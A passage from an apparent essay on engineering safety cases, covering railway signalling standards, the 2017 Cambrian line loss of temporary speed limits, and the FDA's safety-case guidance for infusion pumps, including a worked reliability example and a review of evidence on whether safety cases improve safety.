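7. Show that the remaining risk is ALARP and that the design complies with any other requirements.

The project team planned the safety work and kept a hazard log throughout. It then wrote a safety case, which an independent assessor examined before the approving body decided whether the barriers could go into use. Real assessments cover many hazards, and the second and third steps are often the hardest because new equipment has no history of failures to count.

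The Yellow Book's safety case had much the same structure as the one in EN 50129, the European standard for electronic signalling. The standard calls for a system definition, followed by reports on quality management, safety management and technical safety, then a list of related safety cases and a conclusion. The related cases matter because modern signalling is built from products that railways elsewhere already use. EN 50129 therefore distinguishes three kinds of case. A generic product case covers a reusable product, a generic application case covers a set of products for one type of use, and a specific application case covers one installation.

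RSSB withdrew the Yellow Book in January 2012. By then European law was phasing in a "common safety method" that anyone proposing a significant change to the railway had to follow. The proposer can show that a hazard is under control by applying a recognised code of practice, by comparing the system with a similar one proven in use, or by estimating the risk directly. An independent body then assesses the work. RSSB's *Safety Risk Management* refers companies to a guidance note on this method, GEGN8646. From 2013, a separate handbook, *International Engineering Safety Management*, carried on much of the Yellow Book's advice, with backing from Hong Kong's metro operator.

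### The missing speed limits on the Cambrian line

In March 2011, while the Yellow Book was still current, Network Rail, Railtrack's successor, finished introducing a new signalling system on the Cambrian lines in Wales. It had no lineside signals. A computer sent each train its permission to proceed and its speed limit by radio, and slowed the train if the driver went too fast. Signallers entered temporary speed limits through a separate subsystem called GEST.

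Late on 19 October 2017 the main computer restarted itself, as it did 10 to 12 times a year. Each restart wiped the temporary speed limits from its memory, and GEST was supposed to reload them. This time GEST failed to do so, but its screen still showed every limit in place. The next morning three trains ran without the limits before the driver of a fourth reported a fault. That train had passed through a 30 km/h limit at about 80 km/h, near a level crossing where people needed trains to run at the lower speed so they had time to cross. Nobody was hurt.

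The designers knew that GEST was not reliable enough to do this alone. They had built it to safety integrity level 2, but controlling train speeds required level 4, the highest. So they relied on the signallers to compare the screen with a printed list before letting trains run again. But RAIB's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2019) found that the same software both loaded the limits and updated the screen. When it failed, the signallers were checking old information. RAIB thought a corrupted database had probably caused the failure, but could not confirm it because staff had deleted the data while restoring the system.

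As with Nimrod, the hazard analysis had identified roughly the right danger. It required the screen to always match the data in the main computer. But the software specification did not specify a separate route for the information sent to the screen, and the test meant to cover the requirement did not check what happened if the software failed.

The supplier, Ansaldo STS, had not written a generic product safety case for GEST. Instead, it relied on documents from a French high-speed line that was going to use a similar version, and analysed the differences. In its safety report, which Network Rail countersigned, Ansaldo stated that the French product met its safety requirements but did not mention that the French design was unfinished. The French project later moved temporary speed limits into memory that survived a restart, mainly because of how its staff were organised. This change happened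 to remove the danger, but the Welsh system kept the old arrangement.

Lloyd's Register Rail, the independent safety assessor, raised an observation in its most serious category because it had seen no independent assessment of the French version. Ansaldo replied that the French railway, SNCF, had not asked for a product safety case, and sent a copy of SNCF's comments on a document about the whole French system. Lloyd's Register Rail accepted this and closed the observation before the French system entered service. This failure was subtler than QinetiQ's on Nimrod, because the assessor read the documents and asked the right question but accepted a reply that did not answer it.

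Closing the observation also made others less likely to ask about the missing document. An open observation would have drawn it to the attention of Network Rail's review panel, which decided whether to accept the safety case. Network Rail had little experience of this technology and had brought in outside specialists, but it had not asked them or the assessor to examine GEST's software requirements critically. Another body checked the signalling against European rules, but it had no duty to look at GEST in detail because those rules did not cover it.

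RAIB concluded that a rigorous product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw. Hitachi, which had taken over Ansaldo, told investigators that such a case would have been impossible because GEST ran on commercially available hardware and software. RAIB was right to find the substitute inadequate, since the substitute never established how reliable the automatic reloading had to be. I'm less sure that a product safety case would probably have exposed the flaw, because the same engineers might well have written it, and their hazard analysis had already overlooked the shared software. The later European method is a firmer safeguard because it accepts a comparison only if the other system has already proved itself in use, which the French one had not.

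RAIB recommended that Network Rail adopt a mandatory procedure for its role as a customer for safety-critical software, and that Hitachi review its safety assurance. It also recommended a technical solution on the Cambrian lines so that signallers need not verify the reloaded limits. ORR's *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* (2020), a letter to RAIB, recorded Hitachi's review as implemented. In later letters under the same title, Stewart (2023) closed the recommendation on Network Rail's procedure, and Stewart (2024) closed the one on the technical solution, more than six years after the trains ran without their speed limits.

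## Medical devices: the FDA's assurance case for infusion pumps

An infusion pump delivers drugs, nutrients or other fluids into a patient's body at a controlled rate. A nurse or the patient programs the rate, and the pump pushes a syringe or squeezes a flexible tube to move the fluid. Pumps can deliver very small volumes precisely, so hospitals use them for treatments such as chemotherapy and pain relief. More than two million were in use in American healthcare settings in 2006, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative* (2010), the white paper that opened the agency's campaign to make them safer.

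From 2005 through 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving infusion pumps, and manufacturers carried out 87 recalls. Fourteen were Class I, which means there was a reasonable probability that the pump would cause serious harm or death. A notice in the Federal Register (2010), the US government's official journal, classed about 1% of the reports as deaths, 32% as serious injuries and 64% as malfunctions. Occupational Health & Safety's *FDA Launches Initiative to Reduce Infusion Pump Risks* (2010) reports more than 500 deaths. Manufacturers have to report any death that their device may have contributed to, so the pumps did not necessarily cause all of these deaths.

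A software fault called "key bounce" occasionally made a pump register one press of the zero key as two, which could turn a dose of 10 into 100. Other pumps had screens that didn't make clear whether to enter a patient's weight in pounds or kilograms, and a few pumps caught fire. Manufacturers sometimes gave the cause of a problem as "unknown", but later analysis traced many of these problems to foreseeable design faults. The FDA had been dealing with such problems case by case. On 30 April 2010, it demanded that Baxter recall and destroy all 200,000 of its Colleague pumps in the United States, according to Medical Device Network.

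### Clearance by comparison

Most infusion pumps reach the US market through clearance under section 510(k) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The manufacturer compares its pump with a "predicate", a device already legally on the market, and the FDA decides whether the two are "substantially equivalent". The new pump must have the same intended use as the predicate. If its technology differs, the manufacturer must show that the pump is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions of safety or effectiveness. A pump that fails this test may need premarket approval, a separate route for higher-risk devices.

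Under 510(k), a manufacturer doesn't have to show that a better valve would have cost too much, as it would under ALARP. The FDA's *Safety Assurance Case* (2014), which the agency had to file before it could ask companies for new paperwork, therefore describes the aim as showing that a pump is "comparably safe" to an older one. That standard is not very demanding if the older pump was mediocre.

### The draft and the final guidance

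The FDA issued its draft guidance on 23 April 2010. The Federal Register notice stated that the draft was "not final nor is it in effect at this time", but the FDA said in its white paper that it planned to convert the draft into a "special control". This would have required makers of new and existing pumps to follow the recommendations or do something reasonably equivalent.

The final version, the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), published on 2 December 2014, recommends a safety case but does not require one. A company may use another approach that satisfies the law. The Gray Sheet's *Final Guidance* (2014), a trade press report, noted that the FDA had also softened its expectation of clinical studies. The agency now recommends one only where simulated use can't provide enough evidence, for example because the technology differs from the predicate device's.

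In practice, declining was risky. A company that left out the safety case still had to persuade the same reviewers, and it couldn't sell the pump until they agreed. In its paperwork filing, the FDA warned that without a systematic comparison, a reviewer would probably overlook information that could affect the decision. Some companies may have declined anyway. The agency's trial of safety cases covered 30 submissions between April 2010 and August 2012, but the FDA had been receiving about 31 pump submissions a year, which would come to more than 70 over that period. The others may have had no safety case, or the FDA may have left them out of the trial.

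In May 2014 four Republican senators complained to the FDA that it was using draft guidance to make substantive policy changes. The law firm Loeb & Loeb (2014) reports their objection that the agency's website did not distinguish drafts from final guidance. They also asked how the FDA stopped its staff from following drafts, according to *Senate HELP Committee Asks FDA to Explain its Use of Draft Guidances* (Wasserstein, 2014). The complaint was about drafts in general, but it fits the pump guidance well, because the FDA had been trying out safety cases under a draft that was by then four years old. The senators raised the subject again in 2016, and RAPS (2016), a professional society for regulatory specialists, quotes their concern about people who "feel no choice but to follow draft guidances as if final".

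### What the 2014 guidance asks for

The FDA's definition closely follows Issue 4 of Defence Standard 00-56, which the guidance cites in a footnote. Both define a safety case as "a structured argument" supported by a body of evidence, and both tie it to a particular use and environment. Both also match the depth of the argument to the risk and to the system's complexity and familiarity.

The Ministry of Defence wanted a "compelling, comprehensible and valid" case that the system is safe, while the FDA wants an "organized" case that the pump "adequately addresses hazards". The FDA's claim is narrower, and its strength depends on the quality of the manufacturer's list of hazards.

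The FDA therefore gives manufacturers a starting list. Every safety case should cover four system hazards:

- **Infusion delivery error:** the pump delivers the right drug at the wrong time, in the wrong dose or to the wrong place.
- **Incorrect therapy:** someone selects the wrong drug.
- **Contamination:** the patient comes into contact with a harmful biological or chemical substance.
- **Traumatic injury:** the patient suffers a burn, an electric shock or an air bubble in the blood, for example.

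The guidance then groups the sources of hazardous situations under eight headings: operational, environmental, electrical, hardware, software, mechanical, biological and chemical, and use. Its examples range from a kinked tube to pets and vermin damaging a pump at home. The manufacturer still has to do its own analysis, because no general list can cover every design.

Claims, arguments and evidence work as they do in other safety cases, but the FDA also recommends a "confidence case", a separate argument that the hazard analysis is complete. It covers the techniques and procedures behind the analysis as well as the results. A manufacturer can't prove that it has listed every hazard, but it can explain how it searched, and a reviewer can criticise the search. Making such an argument might have helped the engineers on the Cambrian line, who overlooked the shared software.

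A traceability analysis links every hazardous situation to at least one control, and every control to the tests that show it works in the final design. This reveals missing controls but doesn't show whether a control is strong enough. FDA reviewers also check the arguments against reports from pumps already in use. Because the agency receives reports about every manufacturer's pumps, its reviewers may know of failures that an individual manufacturer has never seen.

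Safety controls can themselves cause harm. An alarm that stops the pump, for instance, may cut off a drug the patient urgently needs. The FDA asks manufacturers to consider what happens if a control doesn't act, acts unsafely, acts too early or too late, or stops too soon. For this list, it cites a 2011 book by Nancy Leveson, the best-known critic of safety cases.

### A worked example

Suppose a manufacturer claims its pump adequately controls over-delivery (giving too much of a drug) when hospital staff use it on adults with the specified tubing. The manufacturer argues that too much fluid can reach the patient only if someone enters the wrong rate, the software sends the wrong command, the motor moves too far or the fluid bypasses the motor. The details and numbers here are illustrative.

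| Sub-claim | Control | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The pump catches dangerous typing errors | Dose limits for each drug | 30 nurses program the pump in a simulated ward |
| The software commands the rate on the screen | A second, independent calculation | Code analysis and tests of rapid key presses |
| The motor delivers the commanded rate | A flow sensor | Accuracy tests at low, middle and high rates |
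| Fluid can't run freely when someone removes the tubing | A clamp that closes automatically | 300 removals with no failures |

The table also serves as a simple traceability analysis. For the confidence case, the engineers might compare their causes with the FDA's examples, which include damaged tubing that lets fluid run down by gravity during an infusion. The clamp closes only when someone removes the tubing, so it would not stop this flow, and the engineers would need another control.

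The clamp test looks impressive, but it shows less than one might think. If the clamp really failed 1% of the time, the chance of 300 successes in a row would be:

0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049

A clamp that failed about 1% of the time would pass the test less than 5% of the time, so the engineers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 1%. If hospitals removed the tubing 100,000 times a year, a 1% failure rate would still mean 1,000 failures. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000 with the same confidence, the engineers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

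They could instead add a second clamp and test it 300 times as well. If both failure rates are below 1% and the clamps fail independently, they will fail together less than once in 10,000 removals. But a bad batch of plastic could break both clamps at once, so the argument now depends on showing that they don't share a weakness. Either test is also weak evidence if the engineers used new clamps in a clean laboratory and hospitals use worn ones covered in dried glucose.

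### What reviewers and manufacturers found

The Gray Sheet's *Early Infusion Pump "Assurance" Cases Inadequate, CDRH Branch Chief Says* reported the FDA's view in 2010 that manufacturers' early attempts at safety cases had "not been particularly successful". Manufacturers were unhappy with the instructions. Baxter wanted the agency to wait 12 to 18 months and clarify the most confusing parts, including the request to show substantial equivalence through an assurance case, according to FDAnews' *Draft Infusion Pump Guidance Needs Work, Devicemakers Say*. I think Baxter had a point, because showing that a pump matches an older one is a different task from showing that its hazards are under control.

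The trial went better. In a later summary, *Infusion Pump Improvement Initiative*, the FDA reported that safety cases led to more clearances and fewer withdrawn submissions. It also reported that its own review time did not change significantly, but manufacturers took longer to answer its questions. The summary gives no figures for these results, and companies willing to write a safety case may already have been better prepared. Clearances and review times also don't show whether the pumps were safer.

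The FDA and commenters disagreed about how much time each submission would take. The FDA first estimated 56 hours, or one hour for each of the 56 hazards in the draft. After a manufacturer objected, it doubled the figure to 112 hours, which it valued at $7,280. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2014) records two further objections. One commenter thought that even an experienced team would need 560 hours. Another had surveyed manufacturers informally and reported an average of 12.83 person-months, with a maximum of 36. At 160 hours a month, that average is about 2,050 hours, or 18 times the FDA's revised estimate.

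The FDA rejected the survey because it didn't say how many hours made up a month. The agency also argued that most of the work was finding and controlling hazards, which the law already required. That is a fair way to count paperwork, but it understates the change a company would notice. If the safety case made manufacturers do a hazard analysis they had previously skimped on, that analysis was real extra work and probably also the main benefit.

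Richard Chapman, the FDA's contact for questions about safety cases, spoke to software certification specialists in May 2015. His slides, *The Role of Evidence in the Review of Infusion Pumps* (Chapman, 2015), consist almost entirely of quotations from the guidance. He stresses that a manufacturer should identify all the evidence it relies on and argue that this evidence is sufficient. A manufacturer that knows of a software bug should also look for the same mistake elsewhere in the code. The slides are a useful guide to what reviewers wanted, but not to how often manufacturers provided it.

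Companies could get more practical help from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), a standards body. AAMI's *Medical device safety assurance case report guidance* (2014), known as TIR38, offers a framework for documenting the safety of a device's design. The edition listed as AAMI (2015) has chapters on the confidence case, common mistakes and writing a safety case for an existing device, and an annex on substantial equivalence. The revised edition, *Medical device safety assurance case guidance* (2019), includes a detailed hypothetical example. AAMI's catalogue describes it as helping companies "comply with" the FDA's "requirements" for pumps, which suggests that the FDA's recommendation did not feel entirely voluntary.

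### Whether pumps became safer

The FDA has not published figures that show whether incident rates for infusion pumps have changed since it began asking for safety cases. In February 2026, *Infusion Pumps*, the agency's main page on the subject, still gave the counts for 2005–2009. In *Should healthcare providers do safety cases?*, Sujan, Habli and colleagues (2016) also found no update on incident rates.

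Serious recalls continued. In 2020 BD began a Class I recall of its Alaris pumps over software and system errors, and the FDA did not clear an updated version until July 2023. But the Alaris design dates from the early 2000s, so the recall is weak evidence about pumps developed alongside a safety case.

Anyone can count newer reports in the FDA's public database, but a rise or fall would be hard to interpret. The agency was urging hospitals and manufacturers to report more problems, so the count could rise while pumps improved. Old pumps also stay in use for years after a new design appears. Class I recalls are a better measure of serious faults, but there are few of them, and a fall from 14 to 8 over five years could easily be due to chance.

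Safety cases were only one part of the FDA's campaign. From November 2011 it also inspected all 20 registered companies then making infusion pumps, and it reported that inspection results improved over time. Even a clear fall in accidents might therefore be due to the inspections rather than the safety cases.

The FDA's website still listed the guidance as final in September 2026. A cover note from 2023 updates the advice on software documentation but leaves the safety case recommendation in place.

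In January 2011 the FDA announced that it would evaluate assurance cases as part of its plan to strengthen the whole 510(k) programme, with pumps as the initial test. Five years later, Sujan and colleagues found that it still asked for them for only one type of device, because it lacked the skills and experience to go further. It does not appear to have made a similar recommendation for any other type since. But in July 2019 it added TIR38 to its list of recognised standards (Mulero, 2019, *FDA Recognizes Standards for Medical Device Interoperability, Safety Assurance Cases*), so makers of other devices can use a recognised guide if they choose to write a safety case.

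England's National Health Service went further with software, requiring the makers and operators of its health IT products to submit a "clinical safety case", again based on the principles of Defence Standard 00-56. The responsible body recruited safety engineers from other industries to set this up, whereas the FDA planned no extra reviewers for pump safety cases.

### The evidence from other industries

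Sujan and colleagues wanted to know whether hospitals should write safety cases too, so they looked at six industries: cars, civil aviation, defence, nuclear power, petrochemicals and railways. An expert in each industry reviewed its literature between January and March 2011, and two other experts checked each review. The team then discussed the results at a workshop with people from industry and healthcare. This was a quick way to collect experience, but they acknowledge that it could miss information or introduce bias.

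The reviewers found that a good safety case helps companies and regulators discuss risk, and that it can help companies in a fragmented industry work together. For example, it may have made newly separate railway companies cooperate. The reviewers also found many bad practices. Petrochemical companies could hire consultants to produce a standard report that did little to engage the people running the plant, and some reports ran to several hundred pages. Regulators often lacked staff, and many had no clear criteria for accepting a case.

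Industries had adopted safety cases because writing down the reasoning seemed better than leaving it implicit, not because of evidence that safety cases worked. A study of oil and gas in Australia and New Zealand found that the industry still accepted them as the most effective approach, but that is a finding about opinion. Aircraft certification is an awkward comparison because it doesn't require safety cases, yet flying has an extremely low accident rate. Tim Kelly co-wrote this assessment, so it is unlikely to reflect hostility to the method.

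They concluded that hospitals should, at least at first, use safety cases to describe their risks rather than to prove to a regulator that they are safe. Hospitals have no agreed level of acceptable risk to argue towards. They would also need to be assured that regulators wouldn't punish them for being candid.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins go further in *Safety Cases*, arguing that two decades of research have produced notations, software tools and ways to calculate confidence, but almost no tests of whether the money would be better spent on other safety work. The main study of effectiveness relied on existing literature and interviews with practitioners about their own experience. Large projects that used safety cases and turned out well provide little more than anecdotal evidence, because nobody knows how they would have gone without them.

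A controlled experiment on safety cases would be very expensive, since a company would have to do the safety work on a complex system twice. One proposal is to start by watching how engineers write safety cases in practice, then test rival explanations of what the work achieves, including unflattering ones. One possible explanation is that safety cases help mainly by making engineers understand their own system better. If so, tools that generate the argument automatically could produce a tidier document but lose most of the benefit.
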